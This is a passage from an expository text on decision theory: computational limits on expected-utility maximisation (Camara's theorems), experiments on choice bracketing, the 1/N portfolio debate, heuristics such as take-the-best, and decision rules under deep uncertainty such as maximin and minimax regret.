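Treating the best load as one more uncertain fact does not help much either. The researchers describe a hiker who starts by giving each item a 50% chance of belonging to the best load. She packs items at random until she reaches the weight limit, and after each attempt she shifts her probabilities towards the items in the best load so far. Savage's axioms permit this because they require only consistency, but the researchers argue that random sampling is often a slower way to learn than a search designed for the problem.

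### Decisions linked by their value

In the knapsack problem, the total value is the sum of the items' values, and the choices affect each other only through the budget. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara studied the opposite case, in which a person can combine choices freely but the value of one may depend on the others.

*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of an insurance company that must accept or reject a contract from each of its clients. The profit or loss on each contract depends on shared events, such as the severity of the summer's wildfires. The company could accept them all, but if it cares about the risk to its total income, it cannot judge one contract without knowing which others it holds.

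In the general model, a person faces n decisions, each with a short list of options. Each option is a lottery, and the payoffs of different lotteries may depend on the same events. Camara calls the person's choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, no matter which, which means they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

He then adds an axiom of tractability. Some computer program must reproduce her choices in every problem of this kind, in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description. The description can be short even when the number of combinations is huge. For 20 decisions with two options each, a list of 40 options describes 1,048,576 combinations.

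This requirement is weak because it allows anything a computer could do in polynomial time, however hard a person would find it. It also restricts how a person chooses across all problems, not her choice in any single one, because she could memorise the best answer to one problem and repeat it when that problem came up.

Camara's Theorem 1 adds the assumption of symmetry, which means that it makes no difference to the person which decision a payoff comes from. If her choices are rational, tractable and symmetric, and P ≠ NP, then her utility function must be a sum with one term for each decision:

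u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)

Someone with a utility function like this can make each decision without considering the others, a practice known as narrow choice bracketing. This makes the problem easy, because with 20 decisions and two options each, she evaluates 40 options instead of about a million combinations.

The theorem implies that an investor who cares only about her total income can maximise expected utility tractably only if she acts as if she were risk-neutral, caring about the average of that income and not its spread. Her utility function has the form f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which can be split into a separate term for each asset only if f is a straight line. If f is the square root, for example, a payment of 1 adds 1 to her utility when no other asset pays but only 0.41 when another has already paid 1. An investor who dislikes risk therefore cannot maximise expected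 utility in every problem of this kind within a reasonable time.

### Why the theorem holds

A caterer's problem illustrates the proof. The caterer is planning a banquet with many dishes and can make each one hot or mild. Every guest has two wishes, each about a different dish, such as hot soup and mild curry, and will be happy if at least one is granted. The caterer wants to maximise the chance that a guest picked at random is happy.

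This is the kind of problem Camara describes. Each guest is an equally likely state, each dish is a decision, and each version of a dish has a value of 1 in the states of the guests who wished for it. The utility in a state is the highest value among the versions chosen, so granting a guest's second wish adds nothing. To maximise expected utility, the caterer must please as many guests as possible.

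Computer scientists call this task MAX 2-SAT, and Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved in 1976 that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. A fast method for always finding the caterer's best menu would also solve any instance of MAX 2-SAT, because the instance can be translated into dishes and guests.

Camara shows that a similar translation exists for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum. For some of these functions he translates a different problem, pleasing as few guests as possible, which is just as hard.

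### Letting a few decisions depend on each other

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for income but not for groceries or clothes. Camara's Theorems 2 and 3 drop this assumption and allow limited interaction between decisions. In one of his examples, a consumer chooses a city to live in and then goods such as petrol and snow boots. How much she wants each good depends on the city but not on the other goods. She can therefore work out the best purchases for each city, one good at a time, and then compare the cities. With 5 cities and 20 goods in two versions each, she needs 200 evaluations and a comparison of 5 plans, instead of comparing more than 5 million combinations.

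Camara calls this family of methods dynamic choice bracketing. He represents the decisions as a network, with a point for each decision and a line between any two whose values interact. The network's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of points, all joined to one another, that can be formed by merging neighbouring points and deleting others. For the methods to work, this number can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, so doubling the number of decisions can add no more than a fixed amount to it.

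Theorem 2 states that rational and tractable choices must come from a utility function that meets this limit. Theorem 3 states that any such function is tractable to maximise if the person can combine her options freely and the function's values are easy to compute. The knapsack problem is still hard, even though the values of its items simply add up, because the budget prevents the shopper from choosing each item separately.

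### The trilemma

Suppose an investor cares about the square root of her total income. She cannot maximise its expected value in every problem, but she could still satisfy the axioms by maximising a different, tractable utility function. Camara's Theorem 4 shows that she could then end up with almost none of what she wants.

His proof includes a problem in which this happens. The investor has 100 decisions to make, and there are 102 equally likely states. In each decision she chooses between a "clustered" option and a "spread" option. The clustered option always pays 1 in states 101 and 102. The spread option pays 1 in a single state, which is state 1 for the first decision, state 2 for the second, and so on.

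In any single decision, the clustered option is better because it is twice as likely to pay. An investor who makes each decision separately will therefore choose it 100 times. She receives 100 with a probability of 2/102 and nothing otherwise, so the expected square root of her income is 10 × 2/102, or 0.196. Her best plan is to choose the clustered option once and the spread option 99 times. She then receives 1 in 101 of the 102 states, which raises the expected square root to 101/102, or 0.990. The table gives the same comparison for other numbers of decisions, always with two more states than decisions.

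| Number of decisions | Deciding each separately | Best plan | Share of the best obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.990 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.9999 | 2% |

More elaborate methods of bracketing have the same weakness. By Theorem 2, the utility function behind any rational and tractable pattern of choice contains few interactions between decisions, so it must treat some large group of them as entirely separate. Camara builds his problem from that group. As the number of decisions grows, the share of the optimum that such choices can guarantee falls to zero.

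A greedy rule does much better. The investor makes her decisions in order, taking account of earlier ones and assuming that later ones will pay nothing. In the example, she chooses the clustered option first. A second clustered payment would raise the square root from 1 to 1.41 in two states, a total gain of 0.83, while a spread payment would raise it from 0 to 1 in a new state, a gain of 1. She therefore chooses the spread option 99 times, which gives her the best plan.

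The rule does not always do this well, but it guarantees at least half the optimum whenever the objective has diminishing returns and never falls as payments rise. At each step, the greedy option adds at least as much as the best plan's option would have added. Because of diminishing returns, the best plan's option would add no more than that if the investor received it on top of everything the greedy rule eventually gives her. Summed over all the steps, the greedy total is at least as large as what the whole best plan could add to it. The best plan is therefore worth at most twice the greedy total.

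The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority. The investor would never accept even a tiny loss on the first decision for a large gain on a later one. Camara also describes a rule that breaks the axioms differently. The investor takes any tractable rule that satisfies them, works out the choices it and the greedy rule would give, and picks whichever is better by her own objective. She never does worse than with the original rule, and she always gets at least half the optimum.

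Camara calls the result a trilemma. For many objectives, a pattern of choice can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it satisfies the axioms, it is tractable, and it guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum. These objectives include the square root and other symmetric, increasing functions with diminishing returns, as long as they grow slowly enough.

### Conjectures and worst cases

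These results depend on unproved conjectures. Theorem 1 assumes only that P ≠ NP, which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed in a 2018 poll that Camara cites. The negative half of Theorem 4 makes the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems remain intractable even for someone who has prepared notes of polynomial length for each size of problem. Theorem 2 uses the strongest conjecture, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, under which some of these problems take exponential time even with such notes. Camara leaves open whether the two stronger assumptions are necessary.

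In April 2026, Camara's web page listed the paper as a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* had asked him to revise and resubmit. The claims in the abstract of his 2024 talk, *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2024), are essentially the same as those in the 2021 version.

Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) argues that the theorems apply to people even though people are not computers. The argument relies only on the assumption that people cannot quickly solve problems for which computer scientists have found no fast method. If someone could make the choices that the theorems rule out, others could use her choices to solve those problems quickly.

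Another objection is that the theory judges methods by their worst cases, which may be rare. Camara imagines a method that finds the best option within a minute in 99% of problems but needs a year for the other 1%. A sensible person would stop after a minute and, if she had no answer, choose something reasonable. Camara agrees, but she would then not be rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. He therefore thinks the definition of rationality needs to be more flexible, not that the definition of tractability is wrong.

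This defends the theorems but also limits what they imply in practice. They do not rule out a person who maximises expected utility in nearly all the problems she meets. Whether she could depends on how common the hard cases are. Bossaerts and colleagues report that little is known about this, although many of the real-world cases researchers have studied are hard.

Newer work shows how much can depend on the worst case. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers a person who makes one choice among a few options after receiving a signal about the state of the world. The person knows exactly how the signal is produced but has to work out what it implies. The omelette would be such a problem if the cook had a complicated egg-testing machine and a full description of how it works.

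Assuming a standard conjecture, Liu proves that no tractable method always finds the best option unless one option is best in every state. Approximation does not help if the method must do well after every possible signal, because no tractable method can then guarantee more than the cook could guarantee by ignoring the machine. But if she only needs to do well with high probability, and the number of possible signals is limited, she can get close to the optimum by simulating the machine many times.

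### What shopping receipts can show

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2011. They asked whether an observer could tell from the purchases of a consumer on a budget that she was not solving intractable problems. As Camara describes the result, if a finite record of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that is tractable to maximise. Requiring tractability therefore adds nothing to the theory's predictions about the record. This is surprising because the consumer's problem closely resembles the knapsack problem.

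The two results are compatible because Echenique and his colleagues consider a finite set of past purchases made without risk, while Camara considers how a person would choose among lotteries in every possible problem, including those the person never faces. A finite record is less demanding, just as a finite list of problems is easier because a person can memorise the answers.

The 2011 result also does little to help the shopper choose. The tractable function that fits her receipts may not be the one she cares about, so she cannot rely on it to find the best basket by her own values.

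### How people handle linked choices

The best-known evidence that people treat linked decisions separately is a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, described in Ellis and Freeman's *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020). Participants read two decisions together and then made both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

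Of the participants, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The sure loss and the risky gain together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations already added up, every participant chose the better one.

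Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in 2009, using real money in some versions. When their choices affected their pay, 28% of participants chose the inferior pair and 11% the better one. A larger share chose the inferior pair when nothing was at stake. They also fitted survey answers to a model in which each person either combined the decisions or treated them separately, and estimated that 89% treated them separately. They proved that a person who treats decisions separately will choose a dominated combination in some problem unless her attitude to a gamble stays the same however rich she is.

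These experiments show that many people do not combine their decisions, but other mistakes could produce the same choices. Ellis and Freeman designed tests that could also reject narrow bracketing, the idea that people treat each decision separately. In their three experiments, participants invested money, divided money between people, or shopped for imaginary goods whose value the researchers had set. In each experiment, between 40% and 43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing but not with combining the decisions, while between 0% and 15% made choices consistent only with combining them. When the researchers assigned each participant to the model that best predicted their choices, 73% were classified as narrow bracketers.

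People bracket even in Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which has only four combinations. This casts doubt on the explanation suggested by Camara's theorems, that people bracket because the full problem is too hard. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) tested that explanation in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, using online workers who decoded strings of letters for pay.

Some workers chose between decoding 15 strings and decoding 30, with the total pay stated for each. Others were told that they had to decode 15 strings, and chose whether to decode 15 more for extra pay. The two groups had the same options, but in one comparison the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 strings and the second only $2.07. The second group seems to have neglected how tiring the extra work would be after the required work. These workers could have worked out the totals by adding 15 to 15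 and the $2 base pay to the extra pay, so the researchers concluded that their bracketing was a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort.

Camara's theorem does not justify bracketing in easy problems. It implies that a person who wants to satisfy the axioms tractably in every problem must use the same separable utility function in easy problems as in hard ones. But she would do better to consider her choices together when that is easy and bracket only when it is hard, even though this would break the axioms.

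People find the best load less often when the problem itself is harder. Murawski and Bossaerts gave people knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items on a computer that added up the values and weights for them. Participants had five minutes for each problem and earned more the closer they came to the best load. Bossaerts and colleagues group the results by the number of items that Sahni's algorithm has to place before the greedy rule can complete the best load. About 77% of participants found the best load when this number was 0, meaning that the greedy rule alone was enough, and about 7% did when it was 4.

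Participants put more effort into the harder problems but solved fewer of them, and they almost never used the full five minutes. They may have stopped at a load that seemed good enough, or wrongly believed they had found the best one. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, adds that people do not seem to decide in advance how much effort to put into a hard problem. Early brain signals were unrelated to a problem's difficulty, which suggests that people discover the difficulty only as they work.

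## Dividing savings: equal shares against calculated shares

Savings can be split in any proportion, and a computer can find the best split among hundreds of assets almost instantly, given each asset's average return, its risk and how closely its returns follow those of the others. But the saver has to estimate these figures from past returns, and her estimates will be partly wrong.

Many people skip the calculation and put the same amount into each asset, a rule known as 1/N, where N is the number of assets. Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer report in *Heuristic Decision Making* that about half of the people studied do this. They add, without citing a source, that the economist Harry Markowitz used 1/N for his own retirement savings, although he received a Nobel Prize for working out the optimal division.

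### Markowitz's rule

Markowitz proposed in 1952 that an investor should look at two features of a portfolio. One is its mean return. The other is its variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around the mean. In a common version of his rule, she chooses the portfolio with the highest value of

mean return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ is larger the more she dislikes risk. This maximises her expected utility exactly if returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and her attitude to a gamble of a given size does not depend on how rich she is. A quadratic utility function also makes the mean and variance all that matter to her, but it implies that beyond some point more money makes her worse off. In most other cases the rule is an approximation.

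Suppose she can also keep money in a safe account, and let each asset's return mean what it earns above the account's interest. If the assets are independent, the best amount to hold of each is its mean return divided by the product of γ and its variance. Two investors with the same estimates therefore hold the assets in the same ratio, and the more cautious one keeps more in the account.

Equal shares are best when all the assets are alike, but they can also be best when the assets differ. An asset with a mean return of 4% and a standard deviation of 20% should get the same share as an independent one with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 10%, because its mean and variance are both four times as large. The general condition, given in *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), is that each asset's mean return is proportional to the sum of its covariances with all the assets on the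 list, including itself.

Equal shares are also best for a risk-averse saver who knows nothing that distinguishes the assets. For her, a 70:30 split between two assets has the same expected utility as a 30:70 split. A 50:50 split always pays the average of the two, so she likes it at least as much as either. She can therefore maximise expected utility by using 1/N, without calculating anything.

### What estimation does to the calculation

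If two independent assets each have a true mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, the best split is 50:50. But a saver who does not know the means has to estimate them. With 25 years of returns, the standard error of each estimate is 20/√25, or 4 percentage points. She might easily estimate one mean at 8% and the other at 2%, since chance produces a gap of at least 6 points between the estimates about 29% of the time.

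If she puts these estimates into Markowitz's formula, she will split her investment 80:20 and expect a return of 6.8%. The true mean is 5% however she divides the money, so the only effect of the 80:20 split is to raise the standard deviation of her portfolio from 14.1% to 16.5%.

The damage can be much worse when assets move together. DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two identical assets with a mean return of 8%, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. An investor who estimates one of the means at 9% and gets everything else right will calculate shares of 635% and −535%. The negative share means that she should borrow and sell more than five times her savings' worth of the second asset and spend the proceeds on the first. The two assets are such close substitutes that an advantage of one percentage point looks like an almost riskless profit.

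### Fourteen calculated rules against 1/N

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), the published version of the same work, compared 1/N with 14 other rules on seven sets of monthly returns. The assets included American industries, national stock indexes, and groups of American companies sorted by size and by the ratio of book value to market price. Some of the rules corrected for estimation errors, some banned negative shares, and some ignored the estimated means.

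In the main test, each rule used the returns of the previous 120 months to set the shares for the next month. The researchers recorded what those shares earned, moved the 120-month window forward by a month and repeated the process to the end of the data. They judged the rules by three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio
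- turnover, which is how much trading a rule requires

None of the 14 rules was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets, as reported in the 2006 draft.

| Assets | Markowitz's rule with hindsight | Markowitz's rule with past data only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
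| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| American companies by size and book value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The hindsight column uses shares calculated from the whole period, including the months used to test them. It exaggerates what even a perfectly informed investor could have expected, because the shares are also fitted to chance movements in that period. Still, estimation error causes most of the gap between the first two columns. Among the industry portfolios, the shares calculated from past data ranged from about −3,800,000% to +970,000%.

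DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data Markowitz's rule needs before it can be expected to beat 1/N. If the investor knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the means, calculated shares win on average when

S² − E² > N/M

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, E is that of equal shares, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side reflects what an investor loses by not choosing the best portfolio. The right side is the cost of estimating N means from M months.

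For the American stock market, the researchers used 0.15 for S and 0.12 for E, so the left side is 0.0081. With 25 assets, M must exceed 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months, and with 50 assets about 6,170 months. Estimating covariances as well adds relatively little, and the published figures are around 3,000 and 6,000 months. If the two assets in the example above are truly identical, S equals E and no amount of data is enough.

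Gigerenzer made the larger figure famous. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes his statement that an investor with 50 funds would need "about five hundred years" of data. That number depends on how well equal shares perform. If their Sharpe ratio is 0.08 instead of 0.12, the requirement for 50 assets falls to a little over 3,200 months. DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they were using 1/N as a benchmark, not recommending it to investors.

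### Replies and newer tests

*In Defense of Optimization*, a 2010 reply by Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, argued that the fault lay in the estimates rather than the calculation. An average of five or ten years of returns can imply, for example, that stocks will earn less than a safe account, which few investors would believe. When they used longer averages, or even rough but plausible guesses, the calculated portfolios did better than equal shares.

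A trade article in Benefits Canada cites this reply and criticises 1/N for leaving out essential knowledge about investments. As a result of this omission, a saver's risk depends on which funds her pension plan offers. 1/N puts 75% of her money into shares if the plan offers three share funds and one bond fund, but only 25% if it offers one share fund and three bond funds, even if her circumstances and the markets are the same.

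Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the design of the original test favoured equal shares because it focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme amounts of trading. They designed versions of Markowitz's approach that required little trading, and these beat equal shares even after high trading costs.

Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, found a similar problem in the simulations that DeMiguel and colleagues had used to supplement the historical data. The way the simulated market was built made equal shares almost the best portfolio. For a typical investor, equal shares were worth 3.89% a year and the best possible portfolio 4.17%, so a calculated rule could add at most 0.28 percentage points.

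In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets, using data up to 2023 and subtracting trading costs. In 72 comparisons with the original rules, a calculated rule had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N 19 times, compared with 5 times in the original study. They tested significance at the 10% level, so about seven of the 19 could be luck. They attribute the improvement to more volatile markets. They still call equal shares hard to beat because no rule won on every dataset and every measure, but an investor does not need a rule that wins everywhere.

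The amount of data made a large difference. When Gelmini and Uberti let the estimation period grow instead of fixing it at ten years, Markowitz's own formula had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in three of the six datasets. For the industry portfolios, its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.065 to 0.395, compared with 0.221 for equal shares, even though the data covered only 41 years. This is consistent with the inequality above, because the required number of months falls to a few dozen or a few hundred when the gap between the best portfolio and equal shares is wide enough.

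### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain results like these by dividing the error of a prediction into parts. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2015), in *Decision Making*, give the formula as

error = bias² + variance + random error

When many savers use the same method on different samples of past returns, their estimates differ. Bias is the distance between the average of those estimates and the truth, and variance measures how far the estimates scatter around that average. Random error would remain even if the savers knew the truth, because next year's return is partly luck. A saver who uses 1/N ignores the sample, so her method has no variance, but it is biased unless equal shares happen to be right.

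The two-asset example shows the trade-off if the true means can differ. Suppose the means of such assets vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 25 years of data still give a standard error of 4 points. A saver can start from 5% for every asset and move some fraction of the way towards the estimate from the data. The table gives the average squared error in her estimate of a mean, in squared percentage points, leaving out the random part.

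| Weight given to the data | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (equal shares) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 100% (estimates taken at face value) | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A saver who ignores the data makes a quarter of the error of one who takes them at face value, and ignoring them remains better until there are 100 years of returns. A saver who gives the data a weight of 20% does better than both. If she estimates from the data that two investments will return 8% and 2%, she adjusts those estimates to 5.6% and 4.4% and splits her money 56:44.

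With γ at 3, the best possible division would be worth an average of 2.42% a year above the safe rate. Taking the estimates at face value gets her 1.08%, ignoring them gets her 2.08%, and giving them a weight of 20% gets her 2.15%. Ignoring the estimates instead of trusting them fully therefore adds 1 percentage point a year, and giving them a small weight adds only another 0.07 points.

Expected utility theory recommends the 20% weight here, because a saver whose prior matches the true spread of the means, and who updates it on the data, will give the data a weight of 4/(4 + 16). Equal shares correspond to a prior certainty that all the means are the same, and taking the estimates at face value corresponds to a prior too vague to have any influence.

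Tu and Zhou applied the same idea to whole portfolios by mixing 1/N with calculated shares. In one simulation with 25 assets, Markowitz's portfolio made up only 16% of the best mixture with 120 months of data, but 92% with 6,000 months. In practice an investor has to estimate the best mixture too, but this is only one number, so the error is usually small.

They then tried several mixtures on seven sets of real returns. The most successful combined 1/N with a calculated rule by Kan and Zhou that already allows for estimation error. This mixture had a higher certainty-equivalent return than 1/N in five of the seven datasets with ten years of data, and in six with twenty years. With ten years of data, the Kan and Zhou rule alone would have done worse than a safe account in three datasets. These results exclude trading costs, which would reduce the mixture's advantage over 1/N.

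Bayesian rules help, however, only when the prior is strong enough to outweigh most of what ten years of returns suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues included Bayesian rules among the 14 they tested, and these did little better than Markowitz's original. With a vague prior and 120 months of data, the only correction is to multiply the estimated variances and covariances by 1 + 1/120, which changes almost nothing. Another rule moved the estimated means between 31% and 66% of the way towards a common value, but the researchers concluded that it still relied too much on those estimates.

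### Deciding by a single reason

The same trade-off appears when people predict which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. They may have several cues, such as whether each city is a capital or has a university. The standard statistical method, linear regression, gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues.

The take-the-best heuristic, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, uses the cues one at a time. A person starts with the cue with the highest validity, meaning the one that is right most often when it distinguishes between two cities. If it favours one city, she chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues. If it doesn't, she goes on to the next cue.

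In some environments, stopping at the first difference gives the same answers as the full sum. If the correct weights of four yes-or-no cues are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, for example, the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, because the weights after any cue add up to less than its own. With weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, stopping at the first difference can give the wrong answer, because two later cues together outweigh the first.

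Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods in 1999 on 20 real problems, such as which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half. Regression was correct 77% of the time on the data used for fitting and 68% on new data. Take-the-best fell less, from 75% to 71%, although on average it used 2.4 cues and regression used all 7.7. Counting the cues in favour of each option, the closest counterpart to 1/N, was correct 73% of the time on the fitting data and 69% on new data.

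Regression did worse on new data because its weights partly fitted chance patterns in the first half of the data, which is called overfitting. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier describe a similar case from business. To predict who would buy again, experienced managers counted customers as active if they had bought something in the last nine months. This rule was more accurate than a statistical model with four parameters estimated from past purchases.

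### Whether less information is better

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such results "less-is-more" effects. The heuristics might do well because ignoring information is itself an advantage, or only because the rival method used the information badly.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love examined this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They built families of Bayesian models in which they could vary the strength of the prior. With a very weak prior, the model was ordinary regression. As the prior became infinitely strong, the model came to make the same choices as take-the-best in one family and as counting cues in another. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. They concluded that giving information a low weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly fit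 the environment.

The savings table shows this pattern, with a weight of 20% beating both extremes. In both cases the heuristic does better than a calculation that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates, but not better than one that accounts for it correctly. By definition, no rule has higher expected utility than the best rule for a given prior, so a heuristic can do better only if the prior is wrong, if the rival method does not really maximise expected utility, or by luck.

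In a well-known example, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 63% of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, but all of the Germans did, and many of them had never heard of San Antonio. Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer explain that the Germans chose the city they recognised, which the Americans could not do because they knew both. Recognition works only because larger cities are more likely to be famous abroad, so it gave the Germans information that the Americans lacked. The example therefore doesn't show that less knowledge is better, since an American who was told which city the Germans had heard of could have used that information as well.

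### Gigerenzer's answer

Gigerenzer does not accept that a Bayesian with the right prior is the proper standard of comparison. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier think optimisation belongs in small worlds such as lotteries and roulette. They argue that outside such worlds, a method that is optimal on its own assumptions may still lead to bad results, and they use Markowitz's rule as their example.

They also reject consistency as the test of a good decision, because consistent probabilities can be badly wrong, like those of Binmore's roulette player. They propose judging a heuristic instead by its ecological rationality, or how well it fits the structure of the environment where people use it. They expect 1/N to do better than Markowitz's rule when returns are hard to predict, there are many assets and the sample is small. On this view, no rule is best everywhere, and the task is to find out which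 rule works in which environment.

This counts somewhat against the Bayesian explanation. The saver in the example could calculate the 20% only because she knew that the true means varied by about 2 points. If they varied by only 1 point, a weight of 20% would give an average error of 1.28, against 1 for equal shares, and she would do better to ignore the data. Real investors do not know this spread and would have to estimate or guess it, and DeMiguel and colleagues found that the available Bayesian rules relied on poor guesses.

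But a saver who relies on 1/N also needs to know something about her environment. In the example, equal shares beat unadjusted estimates only if the true means vary by less than the standard error of 4 points. Gigerenzer's three conditions let her judge this roughly without stating a prior, and they clearly favour 1/N when she has ten years of data on 50 similar funds. They help less when she has a few assets that she knows to be different, such as stocks and bonds. She then has to decide how far to trust what she knows, and equal shares are only one option.

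## Planning a water supply when no one can give the odds

The saver in the last section could estimate returns from past data, even if her estimates were often wrong. A water agency planning for the next 50 years may have less useful data, because the climate is changing and past rainfall may be a poor guide to the future. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

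Suppose an agency can leave its system as it is, expand it in small stages that it can add to later, or build a large dam now. The table gives the net benefit of each plan, in units of utility, in three possible futures. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Wet future | Middle future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 100 | 40 | −100 |
| Flexible expansion | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Large dam | 30 | 50 | 70 |

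If the agency knows the probabilities, it can maximise expected utility. With a 90% chance of a wet future and a 10% chance of a middle one, the best plan is not to expand, with an expected utility of 94. If all three futures are equally likely, flexible expansion is best, with 53.3 against 50 for the dam. If the probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60%, the dam is best, with 58. Each plan is best for some probabilities, so an agency without probabilities needs another way to choose.

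### The worst result and the largest regret

One rule, called maximin, is to choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −100, 20 and 30, so the agency builds the dam. The rule requires no probabilities, but when they are known, following it can sacrifice a lot of expected utility. With the first set of probabilities above, the dam's expected utility is only 32, which is 62 less than the best plan's. Maximin also uses only the lowest number in each row, so the agency would still build the dam if flexible expansion were worth 1,000 in a wet future.

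Another rule, minimax regret, looks at how far each plan falls short of the best plan for the same future. This shortfall is the plan's regret. In a dry future, for example, the best plan is the dam, which yields 70, while flexible expansion yields 20 and so has a regret of 50. The agency chooses the plan whose largest regret across the futures is smallest. The largest regrets are 170 for no expansion, 50 for flexible expansion and 70 for the dam, so the agency chooses flexible expansion.

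If true probabilities do exist, this rule limits how much expected utility can be lost by not knowing them. Whatever they are, the expected utility of flexible expansion is at most 50 below that of the best plan, because a plan's average regret cannot exceed its largest regret. The shortfall is 16 with the first set of probabilities above and 18 with the third. It can reach 70 for the dam and 170 for no expansion.

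### How a rejected plan can change the choice

Suppose engineers propose a fourth plan, a desalination plant that would yield −150 in a wet future, −50 in a middle one and 120 in a dry one. The benefits of the other plans stay the same, but their regrets in a dry future rise by 50, because the best possible result in that future is now 120 instead of 70.

| Plan | Regret if wet | Regret if middle | Regret if dry | Largest regret | Largest regret before the fourth plan |
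|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 0 | 20 | 220 | 220 | 170 |
| Flexible expansion | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Large dam | 70 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Desalination | 250 | 110 | 0 | 250 | not on the list |

Flexible expansion's largest regret doubles, while the dam's stays at 70 because it occurs in a wet future. The agency therefore switches from flexible expansion to the dam. The proposal for a desalination plant has changed the agency's choice between two other plans, even though it does not want to build the plant.

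Maximising expected utility with fixed probabilities and utilities cannot produce this pattern, except as an arbitrary choice between tied plans. A plan's expected utility depends only on its own row in the table, so if flexible expansion has a higher expected utility than the dam when there are three plans, it still does when there are four. The switch happens because the rule uses the largest regret. Minimising the average regret would avoid it, because the new plan raises the average regret of every other plan by the same amount, 50 times the probability of a dry future.

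A defender of the rule could say that proposing the desalination plant changes the outcomes, because residents in a dry future may blame the agency for turning down a plant that would have served them well. The agency's utilities would then depend on the list of plans. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes a similar argument from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who favour regret because today's decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect. That is understandable for officials who must defend their record, but residents have the same amount of water whether or not the rejected plant was ever proposed.

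A policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list, and Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a good reason not to judge long-term policies by regret. They also point out that lists are partly arbitrary, since anyone can divide one policy into many by describing different ways to carry it out.

### More than one probability

The rules so far use no probabilities. An agency often knows something about the odds, but not enough to settle on a single figure. In that case, some rules keep the utilities but use several sets of probabilities instead of one.

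The best-known argument for doing this comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can win a prize by betting on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

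These choices do not fit any single set of probabilities. Someone who prefers to bet on red must think red more likely than black. Yellow wins in both of the other two bets, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think black more likely than red. Yet the choices seem sensible, because each time the person picks the bet with known odds.

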